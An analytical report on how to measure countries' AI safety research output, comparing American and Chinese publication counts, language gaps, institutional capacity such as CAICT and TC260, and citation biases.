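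Duplicate records inflate publication counts. The same paper may appear first as a preprint and later in conference proceedings. ETO merges two records if they share two of the following: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). One shared item is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. A paper can still count twice if its authors rewrote the title, abstract and references before publication. Retitling is fairly common. The team behind the conference tracker could not retrieve 45 ICML 2026 papers because their titles had changed so much between the first and final versions.

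ETO credits each article to the author's employer at the time, so the oldest articles in its count show where people worked in 2019. *Trajectories* cites research by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that deep-learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave universities for technology companies. If researchers move to companies that publish less, American output could grow more slowly, but the articles ETO has already counted would stay in the total.

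### China's smaller place in safety research

China publishes by far the most AI research as a whole, though counts vary a lot between sources. ETO counts 459,932 Chinese articles and 261,681 American ones for 2019 to 2024. *Trajectories*, which uses fractional counting, gives China nearly 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025, and the United States and European Union together less than 25%. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* also puts China first, but the white paper it cites counts 273,900 Chinese publications in 2024 alone, while ETO's total averages about 77,000 a year.

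Dividing each country's safety articles by its AI articles shows how much of its AI research is about safety.

| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles | Safety as a share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
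| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% |

China's low share might reflect the language of its papers, the definition of safety, or what its researchers choose to study.

Missing Chinese-language papers explain less of China's low safety share than one might expect. ETO leaves them out of both its AI safety counts and its overall AI counts, and China still leads in AI overall. The omission would lower China's safety share only if its researchers published a larger fraction of their safety work in Chinese than of their other AI work. To match the American share of 4.5%, China would need about 14,000 more safety articles, twice the number ETO found, even if no other Chinese AI papers were missing.

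The definition of safety matters somewhat more, because ETO counts research on unwanted bias as safety and China publishes little of it. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias from several databases and one fairness conference's proceedings, then screened them by hand. American authors contributed to 389 of the papers, British authors to 79 and Chinese authors to 60. China's share was 19.1% in bias research on language models, but only 1.5% in general work on fairness.

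The American lead in that collection is about 6.5 to 1, much wider than in ETO's safety count. If bias research made up a fifth of America's safety articles, and the 6.5 to 1 ratio held for it, leaving it out would lower the overall ratio from 1.7 to about 1.5. China's share of AI research devoted to safety would still be well below America's.

Different research priorities best explain most of the gap. According to ETO, Chinese researchers put more of their effort into robotics and especially computer vision. In ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, China slightly leads America in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, with 19% of articles to America's 18%. Much of China's AI output is also applied engineering. For example, State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, has published more AI articles than Meta. Japan and India devote similarly small shares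 of their AI research to safety as China does.

Safety's share of AI articles varies widely between institutions in the same country. In China it is 1.5% nationally, but 4.1% at Tsinghua, close to the American average, and 1.9% at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A funder or diplomat looking for Chinese safety researchers would learn more from the institutional figures than from the national one.

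Semafor reported, using an early version of ETO's data, that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. Between 2019 and 2024, safety's share of Chinese AI research roughly doubled, while its share of American AI research rose by about a quarter.

None of this shows how the countries compare in research on misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Nobody appears to have published a country count under a narrow definition for 2025 or 2026. The conference tracker comes closest, but it ranks organisations. MATS, a research training programme, led the most papers (48), followed by the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The tracker's team searched for a chosen list of safety organisations and funders, and found links to them in only about 600 papers. A strong group at a university outside that list would not appear in the ranking. Someone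 could now produce a country count without much difficulty, because the tracker's data are public and COMET has released affiliations for arXiv papers up to December 2025.

### Papers with American and Chinese authors

Some articles count toward both the American and Chinese totals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers. China still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

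China is also by far America's largest partner in AI research in general, according to ETO's *Datapoints*, although growth in joint work had slowed to 3%. Joint papers are especially common among highly cited work. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* found that in 2021 they made up 28% of America's highly cited AI papers and about 17% of China's.

Bias research is an exception. In the papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected, American authors worked more often with colleagues in Britain (29 papers), Canada (17) and Germany (14) than in China (13). Those 13 papers are 22% of China's total but only 3% of America's. If joint papers also made up 22% of China's safety articles, removing them from both countries' totals would raise the ratio of American to Chinese articles from 1.7 to nearly 2. In that case, Chinese researchers would depend on American partners for a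 much larger share of their output than American researchers would on Chinese partners.

In the same collection, Britain contributed to more papers than China (79 to 60), but China supplied the first author on more of them (51 to 47). Britain ranks higher under full counting because it joined many projects that researchers elsewhere led. Full counting could have a similar effect on ETO's safety table, where Britain, Germany and India are close.

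ETO also publishes the number of joint safety papers for each pair of countries and year. It leaves out any year in which a pair wrote fewer than 25, because errors in matching affiliations could account for much of such a small count. According to AI Supremacy Index's *Data Processing*, which describes an online ranking built on these data, the safety file has 181 rows, compared with 10,569 for all AI research. If a pair is missing for a given year, its researchers may have written anywhere from 0 to 24 safety papers together that year.

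## Research published in Chinese and other languages

ETO's count leaves out safety research published only in Chinese, which hides more capacity in some kinds of work than in others. China's research on misalignment and dangerous capabilities seems to appear mostly in English, but much of its work on standards, government testing and policy appears in Chinese.

### How language filters work

A Chinese article enters ETO's safety count only if it is in the database, has an English title or abstract, and describes its subject in English terms that the safety classifier recognises. The language rule is fairly lenient, since an article written entirely in Chinese passes if its journal prints an English abstract, as many Chinese journals do. Gaps in the database probably exclude more articles than the language rule does. ETO calls Chinese the most common language of academic publishing after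 English, but its database holds relatively few Chinese-language publications because Chinese policies have made the data difficult to obtain.

ETO leaves out papers without English abstracts, so a group that starts publishing more in English can appear to be doing more research. Suppose a group writes 20 papers a year, and the number in English rises from 5 to 15. If the rest have no English abstracts, ETO would show the group's output tripling. This could explain some of the 365% growth in China's safety articles between 2019 and 2024.

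The same rule applies to papers in Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Fewer papers may be missing in those languages, but each one makes a larger proportional difference to a low national total. Another 200 safety papers would add 3% to China's count in ETO's table and 21% to Japan's.

### CNKI, the main Chinese database

China National Knowledge Infrastructure, or CNKI, is an online library of Chinese journals, dissertations and conference papers. CSET included it in its collection of scholarly literature alongside Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, arXiv and Papers With Code, which are all mainly in English. CSET's *Counting AI Research* charts AI publications with and without CNKI, because analysts who leave it out may get different results. ETO's database is derived from that collection but now has far less access to Chinese-language data.

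Adding CNKI would almost certainly widen China's lead in AI research as a whole, since China already comes first in ETO's English-language count. It could also put China ahead of the United States in safety research, where ETO counts 5,057 more articles from the United States than from China for 2019 to 2024. If safety made up 1.5% of China's Chinese-language AI papers, as it does of its English-language ones, CNKI would have to add about 340,000 AI papers to close that gap, or three quarters as many as ETO already has for China.

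That number is large but possible. The white paper that Yicai Global reported on counted more than three times as many Chinese AI publications a year as ETO does, although a looser definition of AI may explain much of the difference. America's lead in total safety articles under ETO's broad definition is therefore less certain than it looks.

### What *anquan* means

*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. In English, AI researchers usually separate the two. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) describes AI safety as protection against harm from accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of AI systems from attack. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, translates *anquan* as "safety/security" when the meaning is unclear.

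Translators differ in whether they write "safety", "security" or both. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who publishes translations in his newsletter ChinAI, writes "safety/security". He did so in *ChinAI #343* for the title of a governance report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Concordia's newsletter calls CAICT's set of tests the "AI Safety Benchmark". An English version of a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, has "AI Security Barrier" in its title. Either English word would be a literal translation in all of these titles.

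Names of organisations cause the same problem. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI Security Lab sounds like it studies hacking, but Concordia lists it among China's key AI safety groups. The choice of word can also vary within one document. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists "agent safety" and "AI safety guardrails" alongside "AI application security" and "AI data security" among the 2026 priorities of TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety. A later issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, describes TC260's plans for standards on "agent security".

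*Anquan* also has a political meaning. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the word makes frontier risks, public safety and regime security less distinct than they are in American debate. Chen's essay, for instance, begins with hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up social division. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A Chinese paper on "AI *anquan*" may therefore be about deceptive models, stolen data or censorship.

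The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", which affects keyword searches in both Chinese and English. If 100 of 1,000 Chinese papers on AI *anquan* concerned misalignment or dangerous capabilities, a search for the Chinese term would find all 100, along with 900 papers on other subjects, so its precision would be 10%. If translators wrote "safety" in half of the English titles and "security" in the other half, regardless of subject, a search for "AI safety" would find 50 of the relevant papers and 450 of the others. Recall would fall to 50%, and precision would still be 10%.

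Adding more specific terms, such as the Chinese words for alignment or loss of control, would help, but some of those are ambiguous too. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates a phrase in the article as "intelligence explosion", but notes that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". Someone searching translations for "intelligence explosion", the established English term, would miss the article if the phrase had been translated as "intelligence burst".

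### Counts compiled by specialists

For the 2024 report, Concordia compiled its own list of preprints and papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. A paper qualified only if it studied large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia left out work on protecting data, model weights and buildings, but included work on resistance to adversarial attacks and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

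The list is narrower than ETO's definition but doesn't quite match the narrow definition of safety research, since it includes watermarking and deepfake detection. It is also restricted to large models, which affects which topics look weak. Concordia found relatively little Chinese research on interpretability, which it attributed partly to much of that work using smaller models. An interpretability group that experimented only on small models, perhaps because it couldn't afford larger ones, would not have been counted.

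By this method, China produced an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before the 2024 report, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. At that rate, Concordia would count about 180 papers a year. ETO's data suggest about 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024, roughly twelve times as many. Using ETO's total to measure China's work on advanced models would therefore overestimate it many times over.

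Concordia also identified 11 key research groups. It counted a group as key if any one member was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers. Authors in those positions usually guide the research. The rule favours groups organised around one senior person. A laboratory where five professors each guided two different papers would not qualify, despite having written ten.

The groups included two each at Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, one at Fudan University, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Two others are hard to assign to a country. Microsoft Research Asia is the Chinese laboratory of an American company. The Responsible AI team is part of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but Concordia left ByteDance off its map of groups because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work.

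Concordia's earlier list, from October 2023, had 13 groups. The number fell mainly because Concordia raised its threshold, even though its data showed more Chinese groups taking an interest in safety. It dropped five groups with too few recent publications, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four.

#### The 2026 figures

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the report on July 14, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), this edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

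Output in April 2026 was nearly four times the monthly average in early 2024. This kind of work has clearly grown, but a single month is a poor comparison with a six-month average because researchers often release papers around conference deadlines. Some of the growth may also come from researchers who were already working on safety. For example, a team that tested small image classifiers in 2023 would first appear on Concordia's list when it began running similar tests on large language models.

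The rise from 11 groups to 28 is harder to interpret. If Concordia kept its threshold of three papers, some groups would have entered the count by publishing more. A professor who guided two qualifying papers in one year and four in another would have crossed the threshold without hiring anyone. The figures also don't show that China has gained on other countries, because AI safety research, narrowly defined, has grown very quickly everywhere.

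Concordia has a stake in the growth of Chinese AI safety research, because it organises safety forums in China and meetings between Chinese and foreign experts, and a growing field makes that work look more worthwhile. In 2024 it published its rules for including papers and the list of papers itself, which is a good safeguard because readers can check each entry if they suspect it counted too generously.

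### China's counterparts to a safety institute

In China, several organisations share the kind of work that a single AI Security Institute does in Britain, and most of them also have other responsibilities.

| Organisation | Main role | Examples of its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research laboratory | SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests; OpenCompass, a platform for evaluating models |
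| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | AI Safety Benchmark; tests of Chinese models; research reports |
| TC260 | Standards body | AI Safety Governance Framework; draft guidance on AI agents |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Association of leading Chinese institutions | International representation |

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* says that Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, although several of its projects closely resemble those of a safety institute. The lab's SALAD-Bench includes questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Its framework for frontier risks uses "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" as limits.

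TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it. One vice-chair comes from CAICT, and the others work for a cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a centre that evaluates information technology security. Adding up the staff of all these organisations would therefore count some people twice. It would also give a poor idea of who works on misalignment, because most members of such a group have a background in conventional security.

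Smaller organisations also publish practical work. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, became popular in China in early 2026, the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing its security. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supplied a patch. A count of journal articles might never include a patch, even though writing one shows that people can find and fix a fault quickly.

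#### The association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest to an official equivalent of the institutes in other countries. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Its prominent members include former diplomat Fu Ying, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and State Council adviser Xue Lan. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI risks in the late 2010s, and credits its creation to years of effort by well-connected experts.

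These people can speak to ministers, which makes them useful contacts for a foreign government, but that access is different from a laboratory's engineering capacity. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, saw obstacles to turning the association's ambitions into influence. Because its researchers already have posts at universities and institutes, the association should not be counted as a new laboratory in a national total.

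### Test results without model names

CAICT publishes some of China's most regular safety tests. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publicises the results. According to ChinAI, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

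However, CAICT does not name the models in most of the results it reports. One report said that "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. In one exception, CAICT and the company Ant Group named DeepSeek R1 when they found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories of content.

Test results that don't name the model are some evidence of CAICT's capacity, because they show that it runs tests and finds faults. But they are weak evidence that the tests are good. If CAICT named the model, a foreign institute could often repeat the test and compare results, because many leading Chinese models are free to download. Without the name, readers also can't tell which company failed to fix a problem.

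CAICT's anonymous reporting also affects counts of company disclosures. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of them, counting only results it could match to a specific model, so anonymous CAICT results could not have been included.

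In February 2026 CAICT published a second version of its benchmark, which added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework. The benchmark shows that CAICT thinks deception should be tested for, but CAICT has not yet published results demonstrating that it can test for it.

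### How much capacity language hides

A search limited to English probably misses little research under the narrow definition. Much of the Chinese work that Concordia described in 2024 was the kind that researchers publish for an international audience. Tianjin University's OpenEval tested models for power-seeking, Fudan researchers studied the safety of models that use tools, and a ByteDance paper on making models forget unwanted material such as dangerous knowledge appeared on an American nonprofit's list of the best safety papers of 2023. Six of the 11 key groups had a leading researcher with an award or nomination from a major machine-learning conference, and those conferences publish in English. Bucknall and colleagues also found that American safety researchers have more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

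This evidence is indirect. Concordia was writing for foreign readers and may have chosen examples they could look up. Its selection rules did not mention language, and the groups it found are mostly at elite universities, where careers depend on international publication. Researchers at police institutes, military academies or state-owned companies have less reason to write in English and more reason not to publish at all. A strong group in one of those places could be missing from both ETO's count and Concordia's.

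Filling in missing affiliations on preprints would probably add more research on frontier models to ETO's total for China than translating CNKI would.

CAICT's reports, TC260's standards and Chinese legal scholars' policy proposals are published in Chinese, and foreign readers depend on a few translators. Even specialists miss some of this work. Ding concluded in 2025 that CAICT's tests had become narrower, then found detailed assessments of coding models that he had overlooked. *AI Safety in China* reports that those assessments found most of the models poorly protected against misuse for cyberattacks.

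A funder choosing alignment researchers can therefore learn most of what it needs from English-language papers. A diplomat planning an alert system for AI incidents needs other sources, because the people who would answer a Chinese alert may work for CAICT or the cybersecurity emergency team and have no papers in an English database. These people may not have the skills to handle every kind of incident. The same newsletter describes a report from a state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control over highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

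That ranking may be out of date. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, explicitly added loss-of-control risks. She also reported that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

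Someone with access to CNKI could directly test, with fairly little effort, how much research is overlooked because of the language it is published in. They could look up the senior researchers in Concordia's 28 groups, read their Chinese-language papers from the past two years, and count those on misalignment or dangerous capabilities that have no English version. A second search, using specific terms such as "loss of control" and excluding all 28 groups, would show whether other Chinese researchers are doing such work unnoticed.

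## Citations and their biases

Analysts use citations to distinguish papers that hundreds of researchers build on from papers that nobody uses, since publication counts weight both equally. ETO counts 1.8 times as many highly cited safety articles from the United States as from China. The significance of that lead depends on who cites whom and on how much safety research the citation databases miss.

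### What a citation count measures

Clarivate's *ESI Thresholds*, a guide to a commercial citation ranking, describes citation counts as a form of peer recognition that generally reflects how much other scientists depend on someone's work. The counts don't record why researchers cited a paper. A researcher may cite a paper because her experiment relied on it, because it is the usual reference for a term, or because its author might review her article.

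Raw citation counts are comparable only between papers of similar age on similar subjects. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some subjects have more researchers who might cite a paper. Even within research on AI bias, Shrestha and colleagues found a median of 13 citations for papers on general fairness and 6 for papers on language models, although some of that gap may come from differences in the papers' ages.

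Citation counts depend on a paper's age and field, so Clarivate's *Highly Cited Papers* sets a separate cutoff for each field and year. Suppose a paper from 2019 needs 120 citations to reach the top 10% in its field and a paper from 2024 needs 25. A 2024 paper with 30 citations would count as highly cited, while a 2019 paper with 100 would not. ETO takes the most-cited 10% of safety articles from each publication year. This adjusts for a paper's age but not its topic, so a country gains if its researchers work on the parts of safety that attract the most citations.

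### ETO's top-cited safety articles

American authors contributed to 30% of the top-cited safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and Chinese authors to 16%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The last column below shows the share of each country's safety articles that are top-cited.

| Country | Top-cited safety articles | Share of all top-cited articles | Share of the country's own articles |
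|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Germany | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| Australia | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
| Canada | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| India | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |

The United States leads China in top-cited safety articles almost entirely because it publishes more safety articles. An article from either country is about equally likely to reach the top 10% by citations for its year. Australia publishes far fewer safety articles, but nearly a fifth of them are top-cited.

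Most of these rates are above 10%, partly because joint papers are cited more and each country gets full credit for them. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, CSET found that 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10% of its other papers.

American safety articles average 48.1 citations and Chinese ones 35.5, which makes the gap look wider. But China's output grew much faster over the period, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations.

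China does better in the ranking of organisations. Tsinghua University has the most top-cited safety articles, with 145, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 126 and Google with 119. Each of ETO's three editions has had a different leader.

| Years covered | US share of top-cited articles | China's share | US-to-China ratio | Leading organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 58% | 20% | 2.9 | Google |
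| 2018–2023 | 44% | 18% | 2.4 | Carnegie Mellon |
| 2019–2024 | 30% | 16% | 1.8 | Tsinghua |

The American share of top-cited safety articles fell from 58% to 30%, but in every edition it was 1.4 to 1.5 times the American share of all safety articles. The fall therefore doesn't show that American safety research has lost influence. At least part of the fall in the share of all articles came from changes to ETO's database.

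The number of top-cited safety articles from China rose by about 50% between the first and third editions, from roughly 600 to 916, while the number of all its safety articles rose by almost 90%. The newer articles may be less influential on average, or ETO's new matching program may have credited China with more articles that few people cite.

### Home bias

Researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more than its size would predict. The stronger this home bias is in a country, the more it inflates that country's citation total. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured the bias in *Paper tiger?*, using 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 fields, and about 202 million citations to them.

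A high share of citations from home isn't enough to show bias, because a large country has more researchers who might cite anything. Qiu and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if citations depended only on the sizes of the citing and cited countries. In that case, a country that publishes 15% of the world's papers would supply 15% of the citations to every country's papers, including its own. Home bias is the difference between the actual home share and this benchmark:

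home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of the world's publications

Chinese papers received 57.2% of their citations from China, 42.3 percentage points above the benchmark. American papers received 37.1% of theirs from the United States, 15.9 points above the benchmark. China's home bias was the largest of any major country, both overall and in 18 of the 20 fields.

To correct a country's total, Qiu and colleagues keep all its foreign citations but reduce its home citations to the number the benchmark predicts. Here is an invented example with two countries of equal size.

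| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's papers | 20% | 20% |
| Citations received | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| From abroad | 700 | 440 |
| From home | 300 | 660 |
| Expected from home (20% of citations received) | 200 | 220 |
| Home bias | 10 points | 40 points |
| Adjusted total (from abroad + expected from home) | 900 | 660 |

The adjustment drops Country B from first place to well behind Country A, because it cuts each country's total by its home bias, 10% for A and 40% for B. The same adjustment reduces China's total from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million. China falls from second place to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

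#### A challenge to the finding

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a network of about 45 million publications. They found that China's home bias was no stronger than that of other major countries and had been shrinking for about 15 years. To measure home bias, they randomly rewired the citations between papers, keeping the publication years and the number of citations each paper gave and received, then divided each country's actual home share by its share in the rewired network. Every country they compared scored above 1, which indicates some home bias.

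Some of the disagreement comes from measuring bias by dividing a country's home share by its benchmark instead of subtracting the benchmark from it. In Qiu and colleagues' own figures, China's home share is 3.8 times its benchmark and India's is more than seven times (26.8% against 3.6%), so India has the larger bias by division, although China has the larger bias by subtraction. Subtraction is better for correcting a ranking because it shows how much of a country's total is excess home citation. Division is a better measure of how strongly researchers favour their compatriots.

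The benchmarks also differ. Qiu and colleagues' headline figure pools 22 years, during which China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%. Most citations to Chinese papers came late in that period, when Chinese researchers wrote a much larger share of the citing papers, so a pooled benchmark is probably too low for China. But when Qiu and colleagues split the data into 20 fields and four periods, China's home bias was still 27 to 32 points larger than other countries'.

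The rewiring has weaknesses too. It doesn't account for field, and Deng and colleagues credit each paper only to the first author's country. They also point out that a country leading a subject will cite itself a lot for good reason.

### The American discount on Chinese papers

Another bias works against China. *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) tested whether American chemists cite Chinese papers less than equally good papers from elsewhere. The study started with 751 of the most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of whom worked in China. It matched 6,905 papers led by the chemists in China with 9,287 led by those in other countries. Matched papers came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and, after a correction for home bias, similar numbers of citations from outside the United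 States.

For each paper, the researchers listed later American articles on closely related topics and checked which ones cited it. The average chance of a citation was 3.2%. For Chinese papers it was 0.9 percentage points (28%) lower. Papers from the other leading chemistry countries they tested were not significantly less likely to be cited, and those from Germany and Switzerland were slightly more likely to be.

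The cause of the discount is unclear. It was about half as large for chemists in China who had trained in the United States, though that estimate is imprecise. Researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China had no similar discount, which counts against ethnic prejudice as the explanation. The three economists, writing for LSE, speculated that retraction scandals had made foreign scientists trust Chinese results less. Their data gave this little support, because retractions in a paper's subfield had no clear effect on its American citations.

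Home bias and the American discount can both occur because they affect citations from researchers in different countries. Suppose a Chinese paper would receive 100 citations if nobody had any bias: 20 from China, 25 from the United States and 55 from elsewhere. If Chinese researchers cite it twice as often as they would without bias and Americans cite it 28% less, it receives 40, 18 and 55, a total of 113. Removing the 20 extra Chinese citations would leave 93, which is 7 too few because the American discount remains. The discount also makes home bias look larger by raising the share of citations that come from China.

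Both biases appear in a study of 39 million publications from all fields between 2000 and 2022. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed for the distance between cities and found that American and Chinese researchers both strongly favour domestic work. Chinese researchers also tend to cite American work, but American researchers have almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Other countries have become more willing to cite Chinese work, but still cite it less than expected.

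One study by Qiu and colleagues covered chemistry, and the other covered leading journals, although AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Neither measured safety research. The biases probably exist there too, but their net effect could be different. The United States publishes more safety articles than China, so the largest home audience is American. If that audience also discounts Chinese papers, ETO's top-cited table could understate China's influence even though Chinese researchers cite each other heavily.

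### Two blocs in AI research

The closest evidence for AI comes from *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026). It uses nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to build yearly networks of coauthorship and citation between countries. It compares these with random networks in which each country keeps, on average, the same number of partners and the same total collaborations or citations.

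American and Chinese researchers collaborated with and cited each other more every year, but less than their total activity would predict, and the shortfall became more significant over time. The study combines citations in both directions, so it can't show which side under-cites the other more.

Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Singapore, South Korea, Poland and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. British and Singaporean papers of equal quality may therefore attract citations from different places, and their citation totals depend partly on how many researchers each bloc has.

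### Papers funded by large technology companies

Citations differ by funder as well as by country. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders named in their acknowledgements. For 2018 to 2022, company-funded papers had by far the most citations.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
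|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those percentages are misleading because they come from dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so company-funded papers needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while publicly funded ones needed 893 and the rest needed 380. The medians are a fairer comparison.

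The differences in what these papers cite are much smaller. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups. This is weak evidence that company-funded research is insular, especially since the tendency to cite papers from the same group was even stronger in the other two groups. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.8 years old, compared with about 5 years for papers without funding.

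Company funding doesn't necessarily cause the extra citations, because companies recruit researchers who already have a following and release widely used tools. For example, people who used PyTorch, Meta's software library for machine learning, cite the paper that introduced it. The correlation between funding type and citations was weak, at 0.13, so funding type accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations. The data leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and papers by company employees may not name their employer as a funder.

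ETO's safety figures suggest that only some companies have a citation advantage. Google's safety articles average 200 citations and Microsoft's 100, but IBM's average 45, slightly below the American average.

### How the method can change the leader

In machine learning, CSET put the United States first, while the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) put China first. They also disagreed about natural language processing, where CSET put the United States ahead and ASPI found the two countries about level. The counting rule was only one of four differences in their methods.

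| Choice | CSET | ASPI | How it can change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers searched | Six merged sources, including CNKI | Web of Science | One source may cover a country's papers better |
| Search method | Program that assigns subject fields | Keywords in titles and abstracts | Keywords miss papers that use other terms |
| Credit for joint papers | Full credit to each country | One credit split by author | Full credit favours countries with minor roles in many papers |
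| Papers ranked against each other | All papers in a subject field | Papers found for the chosen technologies | A different comparison group changes the citations needed to qualify |

Country rankings also depend on how broadly the subject is defined. CSET found that China produced a larger number of highly cited papers than the United States in AI research as a whole from 2018 to 2022, even though the United States led in both subfields.

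Who leads can also depend on the citation threshold. CSET found earlier that the American and Chinese shares of highly cited AI research varied with the threshold. In ETO's safety data, Tsinghua has the most articles in the top 10%, but they average 163 citations each, compared with 366 for Carnegie Mellon's and 540 for Google's. Among the ten leading organisations, Google ranks first and Tsinghua seventh by total citations to their top-cited articles. Google might therefore lead with a top 1% cutoff, although some of the difference in citations may be because Tsinghua's articles are newer.

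One institute's figures over time are easier to interpret than a comparison between institutes. In ASPI's latest update, which covers 2021 to 2025, China leads in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 for 2020 to 2024. China's gains include natural language processing, where the United States had narrowly led.

### Why safety research is hard to judge by citations

Much safety research appears in places that citation databases cover poorly. ETO draws on journals, preprint servers and similar venues. A forum post or company report missing from its database can't become a top-cited article, however many researchers use it. The university papers that a missing report cites are also undercounted, because ETO doesn't have the report's reference list. Gnewuch and colleagues note that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels.

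Recent work has had little time to attract citations. The AI conference papers that Gnewuch and colleagues studied typically received the most citations two years after publication. If a group that started in June 2026 publishes its first papers in 2027, citations to those papers may not peak until 2029. Under a narrow definition of AI safety, most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences date from 2025 and 2026, so citations are still of very little use for assessing the people who wrote them.

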